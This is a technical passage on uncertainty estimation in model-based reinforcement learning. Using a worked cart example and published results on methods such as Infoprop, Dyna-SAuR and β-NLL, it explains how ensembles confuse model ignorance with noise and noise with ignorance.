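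In a second task, a robot arm had to carry a box across a table while noise disturbed its grip. With the noise penalty, the arm slid the box along the table and lifted it only where its grip was steady, and it dropped the box in fewer than 20% of runs. On a half-cheetah with random disturbances at high speed, the penalty led to higher rewards sooner.

These results support penalising noise, but they don't test whether it helps to separate noise from disagreement. The baseline, PETS, has no penalty, so a danger affects its plans only if at least one of its particles runs into it. If a route has a 3% risk of a fall, there is a 54% chance that none of 20 particles will fall. A penalty on total variance would also have discouraged windy routes, and on a well-explored maze it would have been nearly the same as a penalty on noise. The box task is even weaker evidence about the split, because the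 planner used copies of the true simulator instead of a learned ensemble.

The case for separation is stronger for the exploration bonus, because a bonus based on total variance could keep the cube at the windy bridge, where there is always more noise to observe. Vlastelica and colleagues make this argument, but their exploration experiment varies only the size of the bonus and doesn't test one based on total variance.

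### Why the safety constraint uses total variance

RAZER's third term deliberately combines epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, because a collision does the same damage whether a gust or a wrong prediction caused it. Vlastelica and colleagues write that separation is "neither required nor desirable" here. To estimate the probability of a violation, the planner fits one Gaussian to all the particles at each step and calculates how much of it lies in the forbidden region.

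Suppose an obstacle starts 0.5 beyond the cart's predicted landing point. With the original total variance of 0.06, the cart has about a 2.1% chance of reaching it. A planner that counted only the noise variance of 0.04 would estimate the chance at 0.6%, and one that counted only the disagreement variance of 0.02 would estimate it at 0.02%.

The simulation method matters even when the planner needs only the total uncertainty. If the obstacle is 1.5 beyond the average position after ten steps, the totals in the table above give a 2.6% chance of passing that point under TS1 and 17% under TS∞. A planner with a 5% limit would accept the plan under TS1 and reject it under TS∞. Vlastelica and colleagues list TS1 in their settings for BridgeMaze, so a constraint computed this way could underestimate the risk from a persistent model error.

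In the test of this constraint, a four-legged robot had to lean over a fragile object without touching it. RAZER almost always avoided the object but moved slightly less accurately. This task also used the true simulator for planning, so there was no epistemic uncertainty to make the ensemble members disagree.

### Removing disagreement from simulated data

A controller trained inside the learned model should experience only the cart's real noise, but TS1 adds scatter caused by disagreement between the ensemble's models. *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Infoprop method to remove that scatter.

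At each step, Infoprop first combines the members' Gaussians into one estimate of the real transition distribution:

$$\bar\sigma^2=\left(\frac1M\sum_m\frac{1}{\sigma_m^2}\right)^{-1},\qquad \bar\mu=\bar\sigma^2\,\frac1M\sum_m\frac{\mu_m}{\sigma_m^2}.$$

Members that predict a smaller variance get more weight. For the original five predictions, this weighting gives a mean of 0.999 and a variance of 0.039. The disagreement $\sigma_\Delta^2$, the average squared distance of the members' means from $\bar\mu$, is again 0.02.

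Next, Infoprop draws a landing from a random member, just as TS1 would. That landing contains both noise and model error, with a total variance of about 0.059. Infoprop then estimates where the real cart would have landed, by moving the sample towards the mean in proportion to

$$K=\frac{\bar\sigma^2}{\bar\sigma^2+\sigma_\Delta^2}.$$

Here $K$ is 0.66, so a sampled landing of 1.3 becomes an estimate of 1.20, with a remaining variance of $(1-K)\bar\sigma^2$, or 0.013. Infoprop draws the simulated landing from a Gaussian with that mean and variance. Over many draws, the landings have a variance of 0.039, which no longer includes the disagreement.

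Infoprop could have drawn from the combined Gaussian directly and got the same distribution. The detour is useful because the remaining variance indicates how far to trust the step. It is zero if the members' means agree, however strong the noise is, and it grows with disagreement. Infoprop converts it to an entropy and stops a simulation under either of two rules:

- **Single step:** the entropy of one step exceeds the 99th percentile of the entropies that the model gives on its recorded transitions.
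- **Accumulated:** the sum of the entropies so far exceeds 100 times their 1st percentile, or roughly what 100 very well-predicted steps would add up to.

It applies both rules to each state coordinate separately, and one coordinate is enough to end the simulation.

On the simulated one-legged hopper, Infoprop produced realistic simulations of up to 100 steps, while two earlier methods had used about 10. Across four standard robot tasks, controllers trained on its data did at least as well as those from the best earlier method of the same type, and the simulations were longer on every task except a four-legged "ant". On a humanoid, learning became unstable late in training. Frauenknecht and colleagues suspect that the controller's value estimates overfitted the data. They found a similar problem on the hopper, where a stricter stopping rule gave the most accurate data but rewards were unstable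 until they added a standard stabilising layer to the controller's networks.

### Infoprop's two assumptions

The method relies on two assumptions about the region where it uses the model:

1. No member underestimates the noise variance.
2. The members' errors average out, so any shared bias is negligible.

The first assumption affects the stopping rules as well as the simulated noise, because the remaining variance can never exceed $\bar\sigma^2$. Suppose four members correctly predict a variance of 0.04 and the fifth, whose mean is 1.0, predicts 0.0004. The combined variance falls to 0.0019 because the formula gives more weight to confident members, and the simulated cart's landing position has a standard deviation of 0.04 instead of 0.2. The remaining variance also falls, from 0.013 to 0.0018, even though the disagreement is still 0.02, so one overconfident member makes the step look more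 trustworthy.

If the second assumption fails, neither rule detects the failure. For example, if all five members predict each landing 0.2 too far, they agree, so a ten-step simulation can end 2.0 from the right place without triggering a stop.

The main evidence for the assumptions comes from a random walk much like the cart, with known noise of standard deviation 0.01. Infoprop's simulations were slightly more random than the real process and had no substantial bias, while ordinary trajectory sampling greatly exaggerated the randomness. This is a favourable case, because even a very small network can represent a straight line with constant noise. The standard robot tasks can't show whether the assumptions hold, because their transitions are deterministic and the paper describes no added noise. The true noise variance is therefore zero, and any variance that the members predict there comes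 from imperfect modelling.

### A safety filter that stays where the members agree

Dyna-SAuR, the safety filter from Eisele and colleagues, trains on Infoprop simulations. It uses the single-step rule to define a *certain set* of states and actions, and counts leaving this set as a failure, like a fall. The filter gets a reward of 1 for every simulated step that is both safe and certain, and a penalty of 100 for leaving the safe region or the certain set. The accumulated rule only ends a simulation early, without a penalty, because a long simulation can become unreliable even without an error by the filter.

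As the controller collects more data, the ensemble members agree over a larger region, so the filter can allow more actions. On the cart-and-pole task, the final controller reached a goal far outside the initial data, with at most one failure in each training run. The method needs a lot of data to start with, 30,000 recorded steps for the cart and pole and 4 million for a two-legged walker, whose six-dimensional actions are harder to cover.

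Safety depends on the model being accurate inside the certain set, so Eisele and colleagues checked this for five successive cart-and-pole models. They laid grids over two slices of the state space and tried 32 actions at every point. All the predictions inside the certain set were within 0.01 of the true next state. The model was also accurate well beyond the set, so the set was conservative. However, the check covered only predicted means and did not test whether a predicted noise variance would be right on a system with real noise. Frauenknecht and colleagues acknowledge in their overview that Dyna-SAuR gives no rigorous guarantee.

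The experiments also don't show how much of the reduction in failures comes from separating the two kinds of uncertainty. Eisele and colleagues removed several parts of the design in turn, such as the way the filter represents its limits on actions, but they kept the same uncertainty score throughout. A filter based on total variance might have done equally well on these tasks, which have little or no noise. The two filters should behave differently in a place like the windy loading door. Total variance would stay high there however much data the robot collected, so a filter based on it would always keep the robot out, while a score based on disagreement would fall as the ensemble members learned how strong the gusts are.

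## When is model ignorance reported as noise?

A filter based on disagreement can detect only ignorance that makes the ensemble members disagree. Some ignorance ends up in the noise term instead, because training fits each member's predicted variance to all the error in its predicted mean, including error caused by ignorance.

### Noise plus squared bias

Take a single state and action. Let $f$ be the true average next state there and $\sigma_*^2$ the true noise variance, and let a member predict the mean $\mu$ and the variance $v$. With plenty of data at this input, the member's average loss and its derivative are

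$$L(v)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[(s'-\mu)^2]}{v}+\ln v,\qquad \frac{dL}{dv}=-\frac{\mathbb{E}[(s'-\mu)^2]}{v^2}+\frac1v .$$

The derivative is negative for small $v$, positive for large $v$, and zero when $v$ equals the expected squared residual. To see what that contains, write the next state as $s'=f+\varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ averages zero:

$$\mathbb{E}[(s'-\mu)^2]=(f-\mu)^2+2(f-\mu)\,\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon]+\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon^2]=\underbrace{\sigma_*^2}_{\text{noise}}+\underbrace{(f-\mu)^2}_{\text{squared bias}} .$$

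Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *One step closer to unbiased aleatoric uncertainty estimation*, derive this for a constant noise level and extend it to noise that varies with the input.

Suppose all five members predict that the cart will land 0.3 too far. Each then learns a variance of 0.13, which is the true noise variance of 0.04 plus the squared error of 0.09. The noise term is therefore 0.13, and the disagreement term is zero because the members agree. The ensemble reports all of its uncertainty as noise, although more than two thirds of it comes from the members' shared error.

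The loss is still lowest when the mean is correct. With a bias of 0.3 and a variance of 0.04, the average loss is 0.03. Raising the variance to 0.13 lowers it to −1.04, while correcting the mean and leaving the variance at 0.04 lowers it to −2.22. Raising the variance alone therefore achieves nearly half of the possible improvement. The bias lasts only if something prevents the mean from being corrected, such as a network that is too small. *Position* emphasises regularisation more, meaning weight penalties, early stopping and other methods that keep a network from fitting its data too closely. Regularisation can cause bias even in a network large enough to represent the truth.

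If the members' biases differ, the same formula counts the differences twice. Suppose the five members miss by 0, 0.2, −0.1, 0.1 and −0.2, as in the original example, but at an input with enough data for each member's variance to match its own errors. The variances are then 0.04, 0.08, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.08, which average 0.06. The disagreement term is still 0.02, so the total variance is 0.08. The noise term is 0.02 too high because it already includes the disagreement.

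### How large is the effect in trained networks?

*Position* tested a ten-member ensemble on an artificial curve. The left part of the curve oscillates rapidly with almost no noise, and the right part is simple but noisy. On the left, the networks smoothed over the oscillations, reported the error as noise and largely agreed with each other.

| Average over test points | 100 training points | 500 training points |
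|---|---|---|
| Bias of the predicted mean | 0.147 | 0.100 |
| Disagreement term | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Gap between predicted and true noise standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.122 |

A disagreement term of 0.007 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.08, a little over half the bias. More data narrowed the average gap, but even with 500 points the noise estimate on the left was still too high.

In the paper's second test, which used records of New York taxi trips, the average effect was tiny. An ensemble trained on 1% of the data predicted an average variance of 0.1222, against a reference value of about 0.1218, although the gap was larger where the predictions were worse. The reference value is the noise term of an ensemble trained on all the data, so any bias that remains with the full dataset affects both numbers, and the comparison can't reveal it.

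*Can we trust our models?* (2026), which deals with classification, disputes the paper's pessimism. It argues that a model's spread can be trusted locally wherever the model is calibrated, and proves that a calibrated model's spread cannot encode bias. Applying this to an ensemble still requires showing that the ensemble is calibrated at the input in question.

Zhang and colleagues try to remove the bias from the noise estimate. They hold the predicted mean fixed, assign each recorded outcome its own estimated noise value, and force those values to average zero. With constant noise and a large dataset, their estimate approaches the true noise plus the *variance* of the bias across inputs, instead of the true noise plus the average squared bias. If the cart's members overshoot by 0.3 everywhere, the bias doesn't vary and the estimate falls from 0.13 to the correct 0.04. But if they overshoot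 by 0.3 on one half of the track and undershoot by 0.3 on the other, the estimate stays at 0.13.

### Hidden variables

A hidden variable, like the worn wheel earlier, can inflate the noise term just as much. Suppose the track's friction shifts the landing by +0.3 or −0.3 with equal chance, and the state doesn't include friction. The best single prediction is the midpoint, which is 0.3 from the average landing in either case, so the noise term is again 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13 and the disagreement is again zero.

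A variance of 0.13 is correct for a one-step forecast, both here and in the case of shared bias, because it equals the average squared error. The cause of the error matters once a planner simulates several steps. An ensemble that treats this variance as independent noise at each step predicts a variance of 1.3 after ten steps, or a standard deviation of 1.14. The table compares this prediction with the real cart.

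| Source of the extra 0.09 | Average residual | Typical (root-mean-square) error after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger random noise | 0 | 1.14 |
| Friction that changes at random every step | 0 | 1.14 |
| Friction that stays fixed for a whole run | 0 over many runs, but +0.3 or −0.3 within one | 3.07 |
| Shared bias | 0.3 | 3.07 |

In the last two rows, the errors all point the same way, so they add up instead of partly cancelling. The ensemble then understates the error after ten steps by a factor of 2.7, even though it overstates the noise at each step.

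Under the convention described earlier, hidden friction is aleatoric for a model that receives only the position and the command. *CLEAR* (Azizi, Bodik et al., 2025) also lists missing input variables as a source of aleatoric uncertainty.

If friction stays fixed for a whole run, though, it can be inferred from the cart's recent landings. A guess based on the sign of a single residual is right 93% of the time, and one based on the average of four is right 99.9% of the time. A model that took recent landings as input could therefore reduce its noise term to close to 0.04. The label "aleatoric" is defensible because more data of the same kind would not help the original model, but treating the friction as fresh noise at every step is a modelling error.

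Khan and Šiljak (2026) state the general principle in *Nothing to Disagree About* that a quantity a model cannot identify from its inputs behaves like irreducible noise to that model, however predictable it is in the world. They studied world models that predict the output of a fixed, pretrained vision network instead of a state vector. In their simulated task, a round pusher moves a T-shaped block across a floor.

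The models received three successive frames, so they could in principle have inferred from the block's motion that the floor had become slippery. Khan and Šiljak tested whether the models used that motion by replacing the two earlier frames with copies of the current one. On the slippery floor, where the block kept sliding after a push, this changed the one-step error by less than 3%, so the models made almost no use of the motion. Khan and Šiljak suggest that the models didn't learn to use it because friction never varied in the training data. A variable can therefore be hidden from a model even when the model's inputs contain evidence of it.

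These models predict single points without a variance, and the simulator is deterministic, so the study can't show hidden friction entering a noise term. Friction was also constant in the training data, so it added no scatter for a variance to fit. Hidden variables inflate the noise term only if they vary during training. If friction first changes after training, the change is a mismatch with the training data, and the noise term doesn't include the errors it causes.

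### Outcomes with two modes

Hidden variables often produce separate clusters of outcomes. Suppose a raised joint in the track catches the cart's wheel half the time and stops the cart 1.0 short. The landings form two clusters, each with a variance of 0.04. A single Gaussian fitted to both has its mean halfway between them and a variance of 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.29.

The Gaussian gives a 15% chance of landing within 0.1 of the midpoint, but the real cart lands there only about 2% of the time. Chua and colleagues note that a Gaussian output is reasonable assuming the system's randomness has one mode, and that a network can output other distributions. A mixture of two Gaussians would represent the joint correctly.

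If the wheel catches at random, 0.29 is the true variance of the next state. The member's predicted distribution has the wrong shape, and neither the noise term nor the disagreement term measures that error.

Contact can also be fully predictable. The wheel might always catch when the cart starts to the left of a certain point, and never otherwise. The average landing then jumps by 1.0 at that point, and a network whose output varies smoothly with its input will blur the jump. In the middle of the blurred strip, the predicted mean is wrong by 0.5 on both sides, so the noise term again rises to about 0.29. This time the extra 0.25 is model ignorance, and more data near the jump would narrow the strip.

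The ensemble members may blur the jump in different ways. In the river simulation by Depeweg and colleagues, the measure of epistemic uncertainty peaked near the canoe's sudden return to the start.

### Why poorly fitted regions stay poorly fitted

The derivation above took the bias as given, but training with the NLL can preserve a bias. Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, trained a network on a sine wave of height 0.4 with noise of standard deviation 0.01. After 10 million updates, the network still had not fitted part of the wave. With the mean squared error as the loss, it fitted the whole wave in 100,000 updates. The NLL failure occurred across different optimisers, settings and network designs.

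The gradient explains the failure. For half the loss used so far, the gradients for one data point are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \mu}=\frac{\mu-s'}{\sigma^2},\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \sigma^2}=\frac{\sigma^2-(s'-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^4}.$$

The first gradient corrects the mean, and it is divided by the predicted variance. Training then goes wrong in stages:

1. The network first learns roughly a straight line through the wave, and its variance grows to match the large residuals.
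2. Residuals above and below the line cancel, so there is little net push on the mean.
3. Random variation between batches of data eventually breaks the balance somewhere. The fit improves there, the variance shrinks, and the gradients from that region grow.
4. Regions that still fit poorly keep their large variance. Their share of the total gradient shrinks, and the network largely stops learning from them.

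A flat line through the wave has an average squared error of 0.08, while the variance in a well-fitted region can fall to the noise level of 0.0001. A point in the poorly fitted region then has 1/800 of the weight of one in the well-fitted region. On the cart, a region with a bias of 0.3 would have a variance of 0.13 instead of 0.04, so its points would keep about a third of their normal weight. The trap is therefore most dangerous in systems that are almost deterministic in some places and hard to learn in others, such as a robot arm that usually moves freely but occasionally touches something.

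Seitzer and colleagues found this pattern when training a network to predict how an object would slide. Trained with NLL, the network fitted the easy transitions very accurately and assigned high variance to a fraction of the others. These neglected transitions were the most important because they captured non-trivial physical interactions.

They trained single networks, not ensembles. But the members of an ensemble share a loss, a network design and most of their data, so several may well get stuck in the same region. Those members would then share a bias that the disagreement term doesn't measure.

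### The β-NLL loss

Seitzer and colleagues propose multiplying each data point's loss by a power of its predicted variance:

$$L_\beta=\lfloor\sigma^{2\beta}\rfloor\left(\frac{(s'-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\frac12\ln\sigma^2\right).$$

The brackets mean that training treats the factor as a constant, so a network can't lower its loss just by shrinking the factor. The gradient for the mean becomes

$$\frac{\partial L_\beta}{\partial\mu}=\frac{\mu-s'}{\sigma^{2-2\beta}} .$$

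Setting β to 0 gives the ordinary NLL. Setting it to 1 removes the variance from this gradient, so the mean is trained as it would be with a squared-error loss. At β = 0.5, the weight depends on the standard deviation instead of the variance, so the factor of 800 falls to about 28.

They tested the loss on the sliding object and on a simulated robot arm that picks up and places an object. In both tasks, the network predicted how the object would move. The table gives the prediction error and the log-likelihood, which is higher when the predicted distribution fits the test data better.

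| Training loss | Sliding object: error | Sliding object: log-likelihood | Robot arm: error | Robot arm: log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLL (β = 0) | 0.0192 | 7.97 | 0.00163 | 18.72 |
| β-NLL, β = 0.5 | 0.0064 | 9.28 | 0.00096 | 24.68 |
| β-NLL, β = 1 | 0.0074 | 6.58 | 0.00102 | 21.32 |
| Mean squared error | 0.0068 | – | 0.00103 | – |
| Student's t | 0.0155 | 11.30 | 0.00117 | 30.44 |

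On the sliding object, β = 0.5 cut the error to a third, and so the squared error to a ninth. If each network's predicted variance matched its own residuals, the NLL network would predict about nine times as much noise variance as the β-NLL network for the same object, and at least eight ninths of the NLL network's variance would be due to model ignorance.

The loss in the last row replaces the Gaussian with Student's t-distribution, which has heavier tails. It gave the best likelihoods of any loss shown but larger errors than β-NLL. A high likelihood is therefore not evidence that the mean is accurate or that the noise term contains only noise.

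Seitzer and colleagues recommend 0.5 as a starting point but don't claim that one value suits every task. Giving little weight to high-variance points is sensible if those points really are noisy. The modeller has to judge whether they are noisy or just hard to learn, even though the noise term is meant to measure how noisy they are.

### Later remedies and their limits

Researchers still use β-NLL. *CAAL* (2026) includes it as a baseline on atmospheric data, with β set to 0.5 and 1. *Halo* (2026) trains time-series forecasters with it and presents evidence that learning a variance can improve the predicted mean, so the variance output is not harmful in itself.

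In *A Tale of Two Variances*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained each model 50 times at each of several dataset sizes to measure how much the scores of its predicted distributions varied between runs. On several real datasets, the scores of single networks and five-member ensembles that learned a variance became erratic at intermediate sizes. At the worst point, on bicycle rental data, a single network's score had only a 5.9% chance of being within 10% of the average over all runs. Switching to β-NLL made the scores much more regular. Zhan and colleagues take this as a sign that the NLL contributes to the problem, not as a full explanation.

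Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, mostly did not see the failure that Seitzer and colleagues describe. Their networks learned good means with the ordinary NLL when training continued until the mean stopped improving. They suspect that other researchers stopped too early because they watched the NLL on validation data instead of the error of the mean. Stopping too early may explain some of the reported failures, but not the poor fit to the sine wave, which persisted after 10 million updates.

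They ran into the opposite problem, where the predicted variance was too small. A large network can memorise its training data, noise included, so its training residuals shrink towards zero and its predicted variance shrinks with them. The formula for noise plus squared bias assumes residuals on data the network has not trained on, so it does not hold for memorised data. Rescaling the variances on held-out data largely corrected this.

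Several other remedies separate the learning of the mean from the learning of the variance:

- **Training the mean first:** the network learns the mean alone for a while before it starts to learn the variance.
- **The "faithful" method:** the mean learns from the squared error alone, and the variance output cannot alter the layers that it shares with the mean. Those layers may then discard information that only the variance needs.
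- **Fitting the variance afterwards:** Jordahn and colleagues freeze a trained network and fit simple variance outputs to its intermediate layers, using held-out data. On molecular, image and tabular data, the likelihoods were usually as good as those of the other methods or better, though β-NLL did better on a housing dataset.

These methods can reduce the bias or measure the residuals more accurately, but they still fit the variance to the squared residual. *Position* makes this point about β-NLL and about training the mean first. Jordahn and colleagues also say that the learned variance absorbs the whole prediction error, which is then treated as aleatoric. Even with perfect training on fresh data, a remaining bias of 0.3 would give the cart a noise term of 0.13.

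### Variance far from the data

In the cases so far, the variance matched some real residuals, but there are none to match far from the training data, so PETS keeps the variance within bounds. The network learns the bounds, $v_{\min}$ and $v_{\max}$, and a small penalty in the loss stops them from drifting beyond the variances on the training data.

The published code applies the bounds to the logarithm of the variance using the smooth function $\ln(1+e^x)$. If $v$ is the network's raw variance, the two steps simplify to

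$$\sigma^2=v_{\min}+\frac{v\,v_{\max}}{v+v_{\max}} .$$

A raw variance near zero gives $v_{\min}$, and a huge one gives $v_{\min}+v_{\max}$, so the upper limit is slightly above the nominal maximum.

If the learned bounds for the wheeled robot in the hall are 0.02, from the calm floor, and 0.40, from the windy door, a member can report any variance from 0.02 to 0.42 in the unexplored corner. If the true noise there is 0.04, the estimate could be anywhere from half the true value to more than ten times it. Chua and colleagues report that the bounds helped significantly, which is plausible because one exploding variance can ruin a simulation. But the bounds don't make the variance rise where data are missing, so a penalty on predicted variance, like MOPO's, can't be relied on to keep a controller out of unexplored areas.

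The bounds can also spread an error from one region to another. Suppose a robot's motion is almost free of noise, but all the members have fitted one contact region badly. The largest variance on the training data is then mostly squared bias, and it sets the upper limit on the noise the ensemble can predict in any unfamiliar state.

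## When is noise reported as ignorance?

Noise in the training data also affects the predicted means. Ensemble members trained on different random samples predict different means, and they differ most where the system is noisiest. Noise can therefore make the disagreement term large, and so appear as ignorance, even in regions with as much training data as any other.

### Noise variance divided by n

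Suppose a member predicts the cart's average landing for one position and command by averaging $n$ recorded landings $y_1,\dots,y_n$. The landings are independent, so their variances add:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\mu)=\mathrm{Var}\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i\right)=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_*^2=\frac{\sigma_*^2}{n}.$$

With ten landings, the variance of the sample mean is 0.004 at the usual noise variance of 0.04, and 0.1 on a windy stretch of track with a noise variance of 1. Bootstrapped members, each trained on ten landings drawn with replacement from the recorded ten, show almost the same spread. Their average disagreement is 0.0036 in the calm place and 0.09 in the windy one, which is 25 times as much with the same amount of data.

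This uncertainty about the mean is real. After ten landings, the standard error of the average is 0.06 in the calm place and 0.32 in the windy one, so an operator who needs the average to within 0.1 needs more data from the windy place. But disagreement is a poor sign of novelty (a lack of training data). If a monitor flags a place as unfamiliar while the disagreement term exceeds 0.01, it stops flagging the calm place after four landings and the windy one after 100.

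Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2022), in *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles*, advise against using the width of a confidence interval to detect unfamiliar inputs, partly because an interval can widen for reasons other than unfamiliarity when the noise varies between inputs.

In an image-classification test in *Position*, by contrast, swapping up to half of the cat and dog labels in the training set raised the average aleatoric estimate and left the epistemic one roughly constant. This is consistent with the formula, because the dataset has 5,000 training images per class, and noise divided by a large $n$ is small. Still, at every level of swapping, images with a high aleatoric estimate tended to have a high epistemic estimate too.

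### When does the ratio of the two terms recover 1/n?

Dividing the disagreement term by the noise term cancels the noise:

$$\frac{\text{disagreement term}}{\text{noise term}}=\frac{\sigma_*^2/n}{\sigma_*^2}=\frac1n .$$

The ratio is 0.1 in both places, which correctly indicates ten landings in each. Mutual information depends on the same ratio, so it would also be about equal in both, at most 0.048 nats.

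The result requires the members to vary as they would if each had a fresh dataset, and to predict the right noise variance. It also assumes that each mean uses only landings recorded at that input. Real models generalise from nearby inputs too. For a straight line fitted to landings from starting positions $x_1,\dots,x_n$ with equal noise, the variance of the predicted mean at $x$ is

$$\sigma_*^2\left[\frac1n+\frac{(x-\bar x)^2}{\sum_i(x_i-\bar x)^2}\right].$$

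The bracket, called the *leverage*, replaces $1/n$. With ten landings from positions 0 through 9, the leverage is 0.1 in the middle of the range. At position 9 it is 0.35, as if the model had about three landings there, and at position 18 it is 2.3, as if it had less than half a landing. The ratio is then a sensible measure of novelty, provided a straight line is the right model and the noise term is still accurate at position 18.

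Neural networks may not follow the $1/n$ rule. Jain and Bates prove that mutual information falls as $1/n$ in classification if the model class contains the truth. In regression experiments, Sluijterman and colleagues found that the variance caused by random training data fell more slowly, closer to $1/\sqrt n$. At that rate, 100 times as much data would reduce the variance only tenfold.

An error in the noise term also distorts the ratio. With a shared bias of 0.3, the noise term is 0.13, and a disagreement of 0.004 gives an estimate of about 32 landings instead of ten. If the noise term is a quarter of the true value, the same disagreement gives an estimate of two or three. Azizi and colleagues treat the ratio as interpretable only when both estimates are reliable up to a scaling factor. Their method, CLEAR, uses held-out data to choose a separate factor for each estimate. Across 17 datasets,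 its prediction intervals were on average 28.3% and 17.5% narrower than those from calibrating each kind of uncertainty alone. But the factors are the same for every input, so they can't correct a noise term that is too high in one part of the state space and too low in another.

### Members that memorise noise

Memorising noise shrinks a member's predicted variance and also makes its predicted mean less accurate. For a model with $k$ adjustable coefficients, fitted by least squares to $n$ landings, the average squared residual on the training data is $\sigma_*^2(1-k/n)$, and the average squared error of the predicted means at the same inputs is $\sigma_*^2k/n$. Both formulas assume that the model is linear in its coefficients and can represent the true average.

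The table applies them to ten landings of the cart, with each member trained on its own fresh dataset. The last column is the true noise variance plus the error in a member's mean.

| Coefficients | Noise term | Disagreement term | Reported total | Correct total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.036 | 0.004 | 0.04 | 0.044 |
| 5 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.04 | 0.060 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.040 | 0.04 | 0.080 |

As members become more flexible, variance moves from the noise term to the disagreement term. The disagreement correctly measures how wrong the members' means are, but the noise term becomes too small. With ten coefficients, all of the ensemble's uncertainty is classified as ignorance, although half of the real uncertainty about the next landing is noise.

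Large networks can reach the last row of the table. Jordahn and colleagues show why the predicted variance then collapses. Once a residual is zero, the variance gradient reduces to $1/(2\sigma^2)$. This is always positive, so training keeps lowering the variance, and faster as the variance shrinks. *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2023) describes this as one of two extremes. At the other, the network predicts a flat mean and fits every departure from it as noise. The paper analyses sharp transitions between these kinds of fit as the training settings change.

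Penalising a network for complexity can stop it from memorising its training data. However, Jordahn and colleagues point out that very large networks can keep getting better at predicting new data after they have fitted every training point, so such a penalty may reduce accuracy. An accurate mean is therefore not evidence that the noise term is sound.

### Bootstrapped or identical training data

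Disagreement reveals memorised noise only if the members memorised different noise. Consider a model that predicts the cart's overshoot (its landing minus the intended position) by copying the overshoot recorded at the nearest starting position. The true average overshoot is zero everywhere, and every member reports a variance close to zero. At a starting position in the dataset, an ensemble with many members would give these results:

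| Members' training data | Noise term | Disagreement term |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0 | 0 |
| Bootstrap samples of one dataset | 0 | 0.022 |
| A fresh dataset for each member | 0 | 0.040 |

In every row, a member's average squared error on a new landing is 0.08, half from the noise it copied and half from the new landing's own noise. When the members train on identical data, they all copy the same number, so the ensemble's estimates of both kinds of uncertainty are zero. When they train on bootstrap samples, each member has a 63% chance of having the nearest landing in its data and otherwise copies one further away. The resulting variance between the members' means is a little over half of the average squared error in a member's mean.

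*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) uses the same kind of nearest-neighbour learner as a classification example. It proves that every model that fits its training labels exactly stores all the label noise in its sample. Copies trained on the same data with different random seeds can differ only because of the seeds, so they don't differ at all when training has no randomness.

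Neural networks do have such randomness, so members trained on identical data still disagree somewhat. Sluijterman and colleagues write the prediction of member $m$ as

$$\mu_m=f+\underbrace{e_{\text{data}}}_{\text{shared}}+\underbrace{e_{\text{train},m}}_{\text{differs by member}} .$$

Each ensemble member's error has a part shared by all members, which comes from the random outcomes in the training set, and a part of its own, which comes from its initial weights and the order of its training examples. The disagreement term measures only the variance of the member's own part. Averaging $M$ members divides that variance by $M$ but leaves the variance of the shared part unchanged. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) finds the same for linear models, where label noise makes the members' errors correlated and adding members does not remove its contribution.

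To measure the shared part, Sluijterman and colleagues trained 50 networks on the same data and another 50 on the same inputs with outcomes newly simulated for each network. The second group varied more, and the difference between the two variances estimated the effect of the random data. On a protein-structure dataset, this effect made up most of the variance when there were fewer than about 5,000 training points, and it was still considerable with many more. On four other datasets, they used a quicker method and attributed 37% to 48% of the variance to random data, a share that the spread among members trained on identical data would not include.

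Their quicker method starts with ordinary members trained on all the data:

1. Save each member's weights 70% of the way through training, then finish training it.
2. Simulate a new outcome for every training input from the finished member's predicted mean and variance.
3. Return to the saved weights and repeat the last 30% of training on the simulated outcomes.
4. Use the average squared change in the predictions as the variance due to random data.

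Starting from partly trained weights keeps most of the training randomness out of the comparison. The method requires 30% more training, and it gave better confidence intervals than an ordinary ensemble on seven of eight simulated benchmarks. But it depends on the noise term. If a member has memorised its data and predicts almost zero variance, the simulated outcomes are nearly identical to its own predictions, and the extra training reveals almost nothing.

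The ordinary bootstrap doesn't rely on the predicted variance, which is an argument for using it, as Chua and colleagues did in PETS. But in this comparison its prediction errors were often about 20% larger, because each member saw less of the data, and its confidence intervals were usually the least reliable of those tested. Jain and Bates used a gentler version that gives every training example a random positive weight, so no member loses any example completely. They suggest this suits neural networks better.

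Other ways of producing varied predictions can overstate epistemic uncertainty when data are noisy. In *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori (2022) fitted models to 1,000 noisy points from an oscillating curve. Dropout, which makes repeated predictions with random parts of one network switched off, overstated epistemic uncertainty within the range of the training data. They judged five-member ensembles the best overall at separating the two kinds of uncertainty.

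### The error of a five-member estimate

Even if the members vary in the right way, five of them give only a rough estimate of that variance. Suppose their means at one input are independent draws from a Gaussian with variance $\tau^2$. The sample variance $S^2$, which divides by $M-1$, is then right on average, but its own standard deviation is

$$\mathrm{sd}(S^2)=\tau^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{M-1}} .$$

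With five members, the standard error of the variance estimate is 71% of the true variance. There is a 9% chance that the estimate is less than a quarter of the true variance. If two unrelated inputs have the same true variance, there is a 10% chance that one estimate is more than 6.4 times the other.

Collecting more observations after training does not reduce this error. If the cart returns to the same position and receives the same command 10,000 times, the operator can estimate the variance of its landings to within about 1.4%. But the five networks predict the same five means every time, so the error in the disagreement term does not change. Visiting other states helps a little because the error differs between states, but neighbouring states tend to have similar errors.

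Sluijterman and colleagues allow for the small number of members by using Student's t-distribution with $M-1$ degrees of freedom. With five members, a 95% confidence interval for the mean then extends 2.78 estimated standard deviations on either side instead of 1.96. This gives the right coverage on average over many ensembles, but the user of a single ensemble still can't tell whether its disagreement is too high or too low.

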